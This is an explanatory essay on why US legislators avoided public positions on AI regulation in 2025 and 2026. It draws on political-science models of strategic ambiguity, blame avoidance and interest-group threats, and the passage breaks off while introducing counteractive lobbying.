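# Why Legislators Avoid Taking Positions on AI Regulation

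## What it means to avoid a position on AI regulation

Position avoidance is any act by which a legislator hides his or her position on an issue. Legislators may ignore a reporter's call, give a noncommittal answer, miss a vote, or help prevent one from taking place. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence, but elected officials in the United States had an unusually strong motive to avoid taking a position on AI regulation in 2025 and 2026, because rival groups with large election budgets stood ready to spend against candidates on either side.

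A local reporter might ask a member of the House of Representatives from a closely fought district whether a company should need the government's approval before releasing a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would give the federal government roughly that power. If the member says yes, the AI industry may spend money to help the opponent through a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *AI is already reshaping U.S. politics at every level* (Birnbaum and Allison, 2026) reported that technology billionaires were putting hundreds of millions of dollars into that year's elections, led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen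 and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

Opposing AI regulation also carries political risk. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, entered Senate races in October 2026 with $2.5 million in advertisements against the Republicans Jon Husted and Roger Marshall. Another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, targeted industry-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts, according to Curi (2026) in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. A legislator who wants to avoid attacks from either side therefore tells reporters that AI holds great promise and serious risks and that Congress has to get the balance right.

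In a similar case in August 2026, Otterbein and Thompson (2026), in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, asked nearly 20 Democrats seen as possible presidential candidates whether they backed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." One answered directly, and about half did not respond, including Kamala Harris, Gavin Newsom and Pete Buttigieg. These were presidential hopefuls, some of them governors or out of office, and a halt is far more drastic than government approval, so their reluctance to say yes is unsurprising. It is harder to explain why almost none of them criticised the idea either.

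### The dispute and its three camps

AI regulation covers at least four separate questions. One is whether the law should impose safety duties on frontier developers, requiring them to test their models, publish plans for catastrophic risks, or keep the means to shut a system down. Members of both parties had bills of this kind before Congress by September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), but none had nearly enough support to pass.

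Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, became a separate dispute because the states had acted first. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025. *As the US Midterms Approach* (Nathan Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump signed an order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. A legislator who wants strict rules for developers may still oppose a federal safety bill because it would replace stricter state rules with weaker ones.

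The third question, about data centres, affects voters most directly. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, need land and a great deal of electricity. US electricity prices rose 6.9% in 2025, and data centres accounted for about 40% of the growth in electricity demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from Election Day 2026 in which 42% of registered voters called limits on data-centre construction very important or their most important issue. The last question is whether government should pause or cap the development of AI itself. Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 is at the most restrictive end of that debate. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and create a Cabinet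 department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

Politicians sort themselves on these questions into three rough camps, and none of the three is a party.

Supporters of light regulation argue that restrictions would make the United States lose its lead over China. They include Trump, Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson says the companies can regulate themselves, and Vance suspects that big AI firms want regulation to shut out smaller competitors. Most of the best-known supporters are Republicans, but the industry also backs Democrats, so Guardrails Alliance had targets in both parties.

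Supporters of binding safety rules want legal duties on frontier developers, with outside testing or a government power to intervene. Their bills tend to have one sponsor from each party, such as Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, or Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. In July 2026, the group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

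Populist opposition to AI begins with concerns about jobs, power bills, children and the wealth of AI companies. Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September 2026. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for senator in Michigan that year, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the left, also supported a pause on them.

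The camps overlap. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-sponsor of a safety bill that includes preemption, spoke at the event with Sanders and Bannon, and Stokel-Walker finds a strong populist streak in Vance. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Coming War Over AI Will Define The 2026 Midterms* (2025) described divisions within both party coalitions and the technology industry. A legislator therefore cannot infer the right position from party affiliation, and voters' party loyalties offer little guidance. GZERO Media cites polling in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

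### Cross-pressure and position-taking

Political scientists use the term cross-pressure when someone's loyalties or interests pull toward opposite positions on the same question. They first applied it to voters. *The People's Choice* (1944), by Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign and examined how their votes related to class, religion and whether they lived in town or country. A prosperous Catholic was a typical cross-pressured voter, since other prosperous people there leaned Republican and other Catholics leaned Democratic. According to Pinner's encyclopedia article *Cross Pressure*, this and later studies found that cross-pressured voters lose interest in the campaign, decide late, split their tickets, and fail to vote more often than other people.

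Legislators face harsher cross-pressure than voters do. A voter's conflict is mostly internal and ends in a secret ballot, whereas a legislator's party leaders, general-election voters, primary voters and donors each control something the legislator needs, and most of them can see what he or she does. *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures* studies one visible result of this pressure, in which legislators sponsor or cosponsor a bill and then vote against it on final passage. Its data cover 46 lower chambers of state legislatures, and the pattern fits the idea that these reversals happen when constituents want one thing and party leaders another. This is good evidence that cross-pressure changes what legislators do, but not yet that it makes them quiet, since a sponsor who turns against a bill has taken two public positions.

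Pinner thinks the early theorists borrowed from physics the idea that opposite forces cancel, leaving the person in the middle inactive, without asking when it holds. People under internal conflict may withdraw, but they may also take one side with exaggerated conviction, or weigh the alternatives carefully and come up with something new. On AI, one cross-pressured senator might say nothing, another might campaign hard for one side, and a third might write a compromise bill. Anyone who studies only the quiet ones will overestimate the link between pressure and silence.

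A legislator who avoids a position on AI regulation is declining to do what political scientists call position taking. The standard account of it is Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), which assumes that members of Congress want above all to win re-election. Mayhew sorts the activities that help them do so into advertising (getting one's name known), credit claiming (persuading people that one has personally made government do something they like) and position taking, which he defines as the "public enunciation of a judgmental statement" on anything that political actors are likely to care about. Roll-call votes, speeches, newsletters and magazine interviews all count. Voters reward the position itself, which Mayhew calls "the political commodity," whether or not any policy follows from it.

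If members of Congress take positions to win support, they will take them where voters reward them for it. Mayhew observes that members make ringing declarations when their constituents agree, and resort to "waffling" when constituents are divided or unsure. In the late 1960s almost any politician could produce a sentence on Vietnam that offended nobody. He reports that congressional offices normally kept two form letters on a controversial subject, one for constituents in favour and one for those against, worded to avoid directly contradicting each other.

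Mayhew notes that some national interest groups, such as the Anti-Saloon League, the American Medical Association and the National Rifle Association, watch every member's vote on a single issue and publicly reward or punish it. The AI super PACs are recent examples of such groups, though the earlier ones did not usually face a similarly wealthy rival on the same issue. Mayhew also argues that caution is the best policy for most members most of the time, but that a member who expects to lose has reason to gamble on a new position. This suggests that the most endangered politicians may not be the most silent, as is commonly assumed. Otterbein and Thompson found that candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms were quicker than the presidential hopefuls to endorse ideas such as a pause on data centres.

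### Forms of avoidance

Some ways of avoiding a position are easier to notice than others. Refusing to answer is the most conspicuous, because journalists can print the names of those who did not reply, as Axios did. A vague answer is harder to recognize as avoidance. *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that when Governor Newsom of California set out AI safety guidelines in September 2026, both candidates to succeed him, the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton, agreed that AI safety was important, but neither would commit to the guidelines. A voter who heard only that both cared about safety would have no reason to suspect that they had avoided a position.

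An even better way to avoid a position is to give a definite answer to a related question. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker replied to Axios by citing a bill to make data centres cover their own energy costs. The reply was relevant, since Axios had asked about a data-centre moratorium as well as Sanders's pause. But it didn't answer the harder question, and it gave the senators a position that hardly any voter dislikes.

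The remaining ways to avoid a position occur within the legislature. A member can miss the vote. Brown and Goodliffe (2017) point out that the rules of nearly every state legislature require everyone present to vote unless a conflict of interest excuses them, so a legislator who wants to abstain generally has to leave the floor. The record then shows only an absence, which can have many innocent causes. An unrecorded vote hides more. On a voice vote, members call out aye or no together and the clerk notes only which side won.

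Setting up a study commission hardly looks like avoidance, because it is a public act with the sponsors' names on it. It may not be avoidance if the legislators want to learn something. But nobody can tell from a vote for a commission whether a legislator would require approval for frontier models.

The least visible way to avoid a position is to keep a bill off the floor. Party and committee leaders decide which questions come to a vote, a power known as agenda control, and when they decline to schedule one, no other member has to choose a side. Mayhew thought that "the crunch comes" on roll calls, because members cannot avoid making a record there on hundreds of issues. But this applies only to issues that reach a roll call. *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* notes that most empirical studies of position taking in Congress have looked at roll-call votes. Such studies have very little data on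 frontier AI, because most bills on the subject have not reached the floor.

### Five explanations of a quiet legislator

An unreturned call from a reporter is compatible with at least five explanations, which differ in what else they would lead one to expect.

The opening example suggests that legislators avoid positions because they fear punishment. If so, members should say less when they face more threats. They should be vaguest where well-funded groups on both sides are active, and plainer where only one side is spending, since one-sided money is a reason to pick that side. They should say definite things in private that they will not say in public. They should also become franker when the threat lifts, after an election or as they approach retirement, even if they have learned nothing new. In September 2026, Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected Trump's description of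 the AI danger as a "hoax", though he too wanted regulation to begin with the industry. This is weak evidence, because Tillis is only one senator and might have said the same if he had been running again.

Lack of knowledge would produce a different pattern. A legislator who does not understand what a frontier model is, or what an approval process would involve, has no position to conceal and, strictly speaking, is not avoiding one. This legislator should be as uncertain in a closed meeting as on television, and as vague about technical subjects that attract no campaign money. Expert staff, a seat on the relevant committee or a good briefing should make the legislator speak more openly, regardless of who is paying for advertisements in the district. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) conveys bafflement in its title,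 but this is less helpful for telling ignorance from tact, because claiming to be baffled is also a polite way of declining to answer.

Another explanation is low salience, meaning that voters give AI little weight when they decide how to vote. People can dislike AI intensely without choosing a representative on that basis. GZERO Media quotes an analyst at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, who expected AI to be "background music" in the 2026 campaign. On this account, legislators are quiet because their constituents aren't waiting for an answer. Legislators in safe and contested seats should then be equally likely to stay silent. When the public begins to care, legislators in many places should take positions at about the same time, starting with whatever part of the subject voters notice, which in 2026 was data centres.

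Events in September 2026 look like a test of the salience explanation. Colvin (2026) reported in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* that Democrats with presidential ambitions rushed to respond after AI executives warned of catastrophe and called for more oversight. Newsom, who had not answered Axios in August, signed an executive order on AI oversight less than four weeks later. The timing fits the salience explanation well, but it also fits others. In the same days, Trump called the warnings a hoax, which gave Democrats an opponent, and many politicians learned new things from the executives' statements. Three days after Newsom's order, CalMatters found Becerra and Hilton still unwilling to commit.

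Party discipline and agenda control would make leaders, rather than individual members, the cause of the silence on AI regulation. If this explanation is right, what members say should shift when their leaders' line shifts, silence should be more common in the party whose president opposes legislation, and some members should sponsor AI bills that they later vote against. Above all, many members should be willing to take a position but lack an opportunity to record it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Hawley and Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, so these two do not seem to be avoiding a position. Roll Call reports that the Senate's second-ranking Republican, John Barrasso, saw no proposal far enough along to get a vote, and that AI regulation did not come up in any depth at the Republican senators' weekly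 lunch during the alarm over AI. On this view, new leaders, or a change of mind among the present ones, would bring votes even if no ordinary member changed their opinion.

The last explanation is that legislators may be less silent than they seem and simply disagree about what the law should say. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has said plainly that she opposes both a light-touch approach and replacing state laws with a weak federal standard. If disagreement is the real obstacle, a reporter who asks about a particular clause should get a particular answer, negotiations should break down over points that the participants can name, and no version of a bill would win a majority even on a secret ballot. Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled by the end of September, and it was unclear whether senators would manage even to introduce a joint bill before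 the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Honest disagreement would stall talks, but talks could also stall because some negotiators preferred that no bill come to a vote. The only way to distinguish these explanations is to find out whether participants turned down terms they had earlier said they could accept.

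## Models of vagueness and blame

The view that legislators keep quiet because they fear punishment assumes that hiding a position loses a politician fewer votes than stating it. The simplest formal model of an election implies the opposite. Each voter has a favourite point on a line from no AI rules to a complete ban, and supports whichever of two candidates stands closer to it. The candidates care only about winning. If one stands at the favourite point of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, a rival who stands anywhere else attracts less than half the electorate. Both candidates therefore move to the median and announce that position.

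Theorists usually treat a vague position as a lottery, in which voters know the possible positions and the odds of each. If a voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance to the candidate, the voter is averse to risk, and vagueness only hurts the candidate. On a ten-point scale, a voter at 8 gives a candidate who stands clearly at 5 a score of −9. If the candidate is equally likely to be at 3 or at 7, the average position is still 5, but the average score is −13. The difference of 4 is the variance of the vague position, and it lowers every voter's score by the same amount, whatever their own position. Every voter therefore prefers a clear candidate at 5 to a vague one whose average position is 5.

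To explain why politicians are vague, a theorist has to drop the assumption that voters dislike risk, that there is only one issue, that candidates don't care about policy, or that they address a single audience.

### Voters who would rather gamble

Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) allows voters to like risk. Positions still lie on a line, and each voter chooses the candidate who offers the higher expected utility, but the incumbent must take a clear position and the challenger must offer a lottery over positions. If a majority of voters like risk over a stretch of the line that includes the median, the challenger can beat an incumbent at the median with a lottery whose average is the median.

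An example with three voters and three policies is enough to show how this happens. The scores below follow the convention in Aragones and Postlewaite's *Ambiguity in Election Games* (1999), with 0 for a voter's worst policy and 1 for the best. The incumbent promises required safety testing. The challenger leaves voters thinking that voluntary rules and government approval of new models are equally likely.

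| Voter | Voluntary rules | Required testing | Government approval | Even chance of voluntary rules or approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Cora | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Ana and Cora want opposite things, but both value testing at only 0.3, nearly as bad as losing outright. They would rather gamble on the challenger, who wins two to one. If they valued testing above 0.5, say at 0.7, both would prefer it to the gamble and the incumbent would win all three votes.

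Even with voters like these, the challenger can lose. If the incumbent could switch to voluntary rules, Ana would score that at 1 and Ben at 0.3, more than each expects from the gamble, and the incumbent would win. But a candidate who promised testing would beat one who promised voluntary rules, with the votes of Ben and Cora. So testing beats voluntary rules, voluntary rules beat the gamble, and the gamble beats testing. Jensen (2007), in *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, credits Zeckhauser and Fishburn with the general result that no lottery can beat every alternative.

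Shepsle's division of roles makes his model awkward to apply to Congress, where many of the politicians avoiding a position on AI are incumbents. He conceded in a footnote that his restrictions were somewhat arbitrary, since incumbents can appear equivocal too.

Vagueness can win votes even if voters do not enjoy risk, provided the options do not lie on a line. Aragones and Postlewaite imagine a country choosing its capital from three equally populated cities. Everyone strongly prefers their own city and hardly cares which of the other two wins. If one candidate is known to favour one city, the other should rule it out and claim not to know which of the remaining two is better. The uncommitted candidate then wins two-thirds of the votes. Those voters have not chosen a gamble over a compromise, because no city is a compromise between the other two.

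Part of the AI dispute resembles this example. Whether the states, an existing federal agency or a new Cabinet department should police AI developers is not a matter of degree, and a candidate who rejects only the new department leaves supporters of the other two options hopeful. But Aragones and Postlewaite show that no lottery can defeat an option that is most voters' first choice, and that ambiguity disappears from their model as more candidates enter.

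### Candidates who talk about something else

Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, disagreed with the lottery theory. According to Jensen, he doubted that most voters like risk and pointed out that candidates do not speak in ways that anyone could interpret as objective odds. He suggested instead that candidates choose which of a campaign's many issues to emphasise. In his account, a voter judges a candidate by adding up his or her positions, each weighted by the emphasis it gets, and the candidate is vague about whatever gets little emphasis.

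Suppose every voter gains 1 if data centres must pay their own energy costs, while government approval of frontier models is worth 1 to half the voters and −1 to the other half. A candidate who favours both policies and devotes a share *e* of the campaign to approval scores (1 − *e*) + *e* = 1 with supporters of approval and (1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e* with opponents. Time spent on approval lowers the candidate's score with opponents and gains nothing with supporters, so the candidate talks about energy costs. The offices of Van Hollen and Booker did the same when Axios asked them about pausing AI. The argument holds whatever the voters' attitudes to risk.

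Page's theory leaves out the possibility that voters will insist on hearing about a divisive issue. Basu and Knowles (2018) argue that parties also have a "clarity incentive" to address issues that are already salient, which competes with their wish to talk about popular positions. They cite a 2004 study by Sigelman and Buell, in which rival US presidential candidates spoke on the same issues 73% of the time on average. If Basu and Knowles are right, legislators can change the subject with little political risk only while few voters care about frontier AI.

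### Keeping a free hand

In the models so far, candidates want only to win. In *The Politics of Ambiguity* (working paper 1987, final version 1990), Alesina and Cukierman gave politicians policy goals as well and asked whether an incumbent would choose to keep voters unsure of those goals.

In the model, the incumbent party serves one term and, if reelected, a second and last one. In the last term it follows its own preferences. Voters know this, so they use the first term to work out what the party really wants. They see the results of policy but not the decisions behind them, and chance events also affect the results.

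If there were no such noise, voters could infer the party's preferences exactly from the results. Pretending to be moderate would gain the party nothing, so it would follow its ideal policy and accept the electoral consequences. With some noise, a moderate first term shifts voters' estimate of those preferences, so the party can give up a little of what it wants to improve its chance of re-election. Alesina and Cukierman prove that for some values of their parameters the party chooses procedures that create noise even though it could have eliminated it. They also prove that this can remain true when the median voter is mildly averse to risk. If voters in the model know that the party has come to care more about holding office, they discount its moderation accordingly.

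The incentive to be vague disappears if the party does not care about the future, or if it cares only about office and faces risk-averse voters. It is also absent for retiring politicians such as Tillis. It grows stronger when the party can be vague without losing control over policy. Silence about AI is this kind of vagueness, because a senator who tells reporters nothing can still vote as he or she pleases.

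Aragonès and Neeman (1996), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, reach a similar result by assuming that politicians value flexibility once in office. In their model, voters dislike vagueness, but both candidates are vague anyway if they value flexibility enough. AI gives politicians an unusually good reason to want flexibility, since a pledge about today's models may look foolish before their term ends.

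Uncertainty about the voters is another reason to wait. Jensen describes a 2005 model of US presidential primaries by Meirowitz in which candidates wait until the general election to announce a policy. They know more about the electorate by then, and committing earlier would make them an easier target for an opponent who had not committed. This may be why the presidential hopefuls, with more than two years to go, were slower than the midterm candidates to take a position on AI.

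### One statement, two audiences

The model closest to a cross-pressured legislator's situation comes from research on European parties. *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multi-Party Competition* (Bräuninger and Giger, 2016) starts with a party leader who must win votes from the public and keep the support of party members, who can replace the leader. All of them dislike risk. If the leader cared only about votes, the best platform would be a perfectly clear one at the average voter's position.

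Vagueness works because party members already think they know where the leader stands. Suppose they believe the leader is between 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and the party publishes a platform that could mean anything from 5 to 8. Members combine the two and conclude that the leader is between 7 and 8. Ordinary voters, who had no particular idea of the leader's position, take the platform at face value and place the leader around 6.5. After reading the same platform, each group thinks the leader is closer to its own view than the other group does.

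The equations have no simple solution, so Bräuninger and Giger simulated 100 elections, each with 1,000 voters and three, five or seven parties. Platforms were vaguer when the decisive party member was further from the centre of the electorate.

They then tested the idea on the manifestos of 321 parties in 59 sets of elections across 14 Western European democracies. Their method gives each word a left-right score based on how often left-wing and right-wing parties use it. The average of a manifesto's word scores is its position, and their spread is its vagueness, so a manifesto that mixes left-wing and right-wing vocabulary counts as vague. Centrist parties were the least vague, and vagueness rose towards both extremes, forming a U shape. If no such pattern existed, the chance of finding a U this clear would be about 0.2%. Randomly generated manifestos did not produce a U, so the pattern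 is probably not an artefact of the method.

That evidence is decent but less direct than the abstract suggests. Bräuninger and Giger could not observe the electoral pull on each party, so they tested whether extreme parties are vaguer. The theory implies that they are if their members also disagree most with the public. The measure also misses silence, which they admit would be a serious problem for anyone studying a single issue, and AI regulation is one.

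The two audiences can also be the median voter and campaign contributors, instead of voters and party members. In Alesina and Holden's (2008) *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections*, candidates use vagueness to balance the median voter against contributors.

### Blame and traceability

All these models give equal weight to votes won and votes lost. But Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians are motivated mainly by the wish to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily by the wish to claim credit for popular ones. He attributed this to a "negativity bias" among voters, who are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

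In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), Weaver separated two parts of the bias. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky called loss aversion, and they also give more attention to bad news. For example, a rule on where data centres may be built might save 1,000 households $10 a month each and cost another 1,000 households the same amount. If, for illustration, a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, a legislator who votes for the rule earns twice as much resentment as gratitude. The rule would have to save $20 for every $10 it cost for the two to balance, and attack advertisements could raise that threshold further.

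Weaver's (1986) strategies for avoiding blame include limiting the agenda, passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and jumping on the bandwagon. On AI, these would mean keeping a bill off the floor, handing the decision to a commission or agency, blaming the companies or the other party, and joining the popular side once it is clear which side that is. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish avoiding blame in anticipation of an event from avoiding it in reaction to one. Keeping AI off the agenda is anticipatory, while most scapegoating is possible only after something goes wrong.

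Legislators can shift blame to an agency by giving it the power to block dangerous models, even though this may look like the boldest position available. The agency would be blamed both for delaying a useful model and for allowing a harmful one.

Weaver's later examples show that passing the buck often fails. A commission under President Reagan helped save Social Security in 1983, but the commission nearly collapsed, and both parties knew that without a deal the programme would be unable to pay full benefits within months. The Bowles-Simpson commission on the deficit did not get enough votes to send its proposals to Congress. Weaver concludes that commissions work best where the parties disagree only modestly and mainly need protection from blame for an unpopular decision. AI may meet that condition better than taxes do, since voters in both parties are about equally worried about it. But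 frontier AI has no deadline like the one Social Security faced, so legislators can use a commission to put off a decision.

The blame a legislator has to fear depends on traceability, meaning how easily voters can connect a result they dislike to that legislator's actions. The idea comes from Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), which stressed the "causal chain that links a policy instrument with its policy effects" (quoted in the preprint *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*). According to study notes on the book, *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), people notice an effect more readily when it is large, when it falls on a particular group or place, and when few steps separate it from the policy.

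The best evidence in these works concerns credit rather than blame. Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* compares two 1930s New Deal employment programmes. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers itself, and it increased support for the Democrats who had created it. The Public Works Administration subsidised private employers, and Hamel found no discernible effect on voting. People may have valued these jobs just as much, but the government's role in them was harder to see.

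If Congress required government approval of frontier models, the costs would come early and fall on companies that everyone can name. The main benefit would be preventing a disaster, which nobody would notice. If Congress does nothing and a disaster follows years later, the missing law will be linked to the harm only through a developer's choices, and perhaps a criminal's, and hundreds of members will have shared in the inaction. A legislator who looks only at traceability will therefore avoid supporting approval. The effects of data centres are much easier to trace, because residents get an electricity bill every month and live near the building.

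A large enough disaster could suddenly change legislators' incentives. Reporters would look up who had voted against safety rules, and a recorded vote would make it easy to connect a member to the harm. Traceability therefore gives most members a reason to prefer no vote to a vote on either side. Avoiding a vote protects party leaders less, since the person who kept a bill off the floor is easier to name than the members who never had to vote on it. Asbestos is a useful precedent for slow harms because its victims often fall ill decades after exposure, and *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame* applies the same body of theory to US asbestos policy from the 1920s through the 1980s.

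### Where the models fail

The evidence goes against Shepsle's main assumption, that the challenger faces a majority of voters who like risk. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-Dependent Voting and Political Ambiguity*, report that voters are on average somewhat averse to risk. That damages his explanation much more than Page's or Bräuninger and Giger's, neither of which requires voters to like risk. It may also be a mistake to treat vagueness as a lottery with known odds. Tiemann (2025), who replicated and extended Tomz and Van Houweling's (2009) experiments on vague candidates, considers this approach insufficient for real elections, where nobody knows the odds.

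It is also hard to tell from the victories of vague politicians whether vagueness helped them. *Ambiguity and Representation*, by Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, models an election in which the more moderate candidate wins with a platform that is vaguer than voters would like. Vague candidates do well in that model because they are moderate.

A more serious gap, for AI in 2026, is that these models assume nobody else tries to influence how voters interpret a candidate's silence. In the example of Ana, Ben and Cora, the challenger won because Cora thought there was an even chance of government approval. If the incumbent's allies run advertisements that persuade her the challenger is 80% likely to favour voluntary rules, the gamble is worth 0.2 to her, less than the 0.3 she gets from testing, and the incumbent wins by two to one. If they also persuade Ana, with different advertisements, that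 the challenger secretly favours approval, the incumbent wins all three votes. A candidate who says nothing about AI has given voters no reason to disbelieve either advertisement, and in 2026 groups on both sides had the money to run them.

Whether voters believe such advertisements probably depends on what they already think of the candidate. In Jensen's model, people who like a candidate read vague statements as closer to their own views, and people who dislike the candidate read them as further away, so vagueness helps popular candidates. Jensen concedes that the evidence for this habit is weak, and the most careful studies he cites did not find compelling signs of it.

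Voters may also take silence as a sign that a candidate holds an unpopular view. Suppose most voters want required testing, and candidates can prove their position by sponsoring a bill. Every candidate who favours testing has a reason to sponsor one, so voters can infer that the rest favour something less popular. Those with the next most popular view then gain by revealing it, and this continues until only candidates with the least popular view are silent. Cataife, who studies why candidates don't discuss relevant issues, says that rational-choice theory has produced strong negative results on the question.

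The inference from silence fails if candidates cannot prove anything. Aragones and Postlewaite describe a 1992 result by Harrington in which candidates face no penalty for what they say, so they all make the same campaign statement and voters learn nothing from it. Any candidate can say, for example, that AI holds great promise and serious risks. The inference also fails if voters can attribute silence to an innocent cause. A legislator whose constituents assume that nobody in Congress understands AI can stay quiet with little penalty, but a member of the committee that writes the bills can hardly use that excuse.

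## Models of rival donors who threaten and pay

A candidate who says nothing about AI has to consider the groups that pay for advertisements as well as voters. Such a group can reward a candidate for taking its side and threaten to spend against one who refuses. The threat may matter more than the reward, because when it succeeds the group spends nothing and the spending records don't show it.

### Threats that work unspent

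In older theories of how industries capture their regulators, interest groups could only offer rewards, so an honest official was safe from them. In Dal Bó and Di Tella's *Capture by Threat* (2003), the groups can only punish. Chance events change the conditions that policy has to meet. Without pressure groups, a policymaker who wants re-election chooses good policy in all conditions. If a group can harass the policymaker, they choose good policy in only some conditions, however able and honest they are. Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known good people in government who took no money but still could not deliver good regulation, because officials think about the harm to themselves and their families.

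In *Plata o Plomo?*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006) count ordinary tactics such as smear campaigns and negative advertising as punishment, along with lawsuits and physical attacks. They point out that politicians' complaints about such campaigns would make no sense if groups offered only bribes, since anyone can decline a bribe.

Threats have a credibility problem, however, because once an official has refused, punishing him costs the group money and wins it nothing in that case. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why a group would still punish him. In its numerical example, a group approaches ten officials in turn, each of whom wants 3 units of compensation to grant a favour. Punishment costs the official 1.3 and the group 1, and the officials are unsure whether the group is the kind that always punishes. The group would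 certainly punish a refusal by any of the first six, to keep the later ones afraid, so each of those six settles for 3 − 1.3 = 1.7. As fewer officials remain, the threat weakens and the price rises back towards 3. A super PAC that plans to spend in the next five elections is therefore a more credible threat than one that will close after this election.

Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, model an election in which an interest group uses both payments and threats. The group first tells two candidates what it will give each of them, depending on the positions both take on a policy that the group wants and voters mildly dislike. The candidates then choose how far to support the policy.

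Suppose the group will pay the stronger candidate $2,000 for her support and give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. Supporting the policy loses her some votes, and that loss can be measured by the cost of the advertising needed to win them back. She will accept a loss of up to *T* + *P* − *Q*, where *T* is the threatened gift to her opponent, *P* is the payment to her, and *Q* is whatever her opponent receives even if she cooperates. Here that is 10,000 + 2,000 − 0, or $12,000. Her opponent faces the same threat but is offered no payment, so the limit there is 10,000 + 0 − 2,000, or $8,000. The group spends $2,000 and gets support that would have cost $20,000 without threats. In a close race, it may spend nothing, because both candidates give in when each is threatened with a gift to the other.

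Chamon and Kaplan use the threat of funding opponents to explain why industries give politicians so little compared with what they gain from government. The US sugar programme brought the industry a net gain of over $1 billion in 1998, but the industry contributed only $2.8 million over that two-year election cycle. Eleven sugar committees each had enough in reserve to give the legal maximum of $10,000 to the opponent of any House member who went against the industry, so each winner faced a threat of $110,000. Over 435 seats that comes to $48 million, about 40 times what the committees gave in House races. The committees can use the same reserve to threaten every member at once, as long as few members defy them.

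The evidence for this theory is indirect. In House elections from 1984 to 1990, committees that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race. Even in the 38 closest contests, only 7.4% of their money went to races where they funded both candidates, while standard models predicted that all of it would. This is evidence against the standard models, but it doesn't show that anyone made threats, because a committee that preferred one candidate would also give to only one side. Chamon and Kaplan concede that explicit threats are hard to document. Their best illustration is the tobacco industry, which gave 49% of its contributions to Democrats in 1990 and 21% in the 1998 cycle, after Democrats had backed laws that harmed it.

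Two court decisions in 2010 allowed unlimited independent spending on elections, so a group can now threaten to spend far more than $10,000. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that interest groups' influence must have grown, although large groups might spend less. The sums AI groups reported in 2026 are therefore an unreliable guide to their influence. Heavy spending might mean a group was building a reputation, or that its threats had failed.

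Neither model predicts that candidates will stay silent. A candidate who faces one group with a credible threat should do what it wants. Silence makes sense only if taking either side would hurt the candidate, because a second group or the voters would punish it, for example, and if the groups leave silent candidates alone. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, the group punishes any candidate who gives it no support, including one who never mentions the subject. Silence protects a legislator from an AI super PAC only if the super PAC attacks opponents and ignores those who take no position.

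### Money that offsets money

Chamon and Kaplan model a single group and leave rival groups for later work. The standard theory of rivals comes from Austen-Smith and Wright's *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994), which addresses why groups lobby legislators who already agree with them. On this theory, they do so mainly to counteract opponents who are trying to change those legislators' minds.

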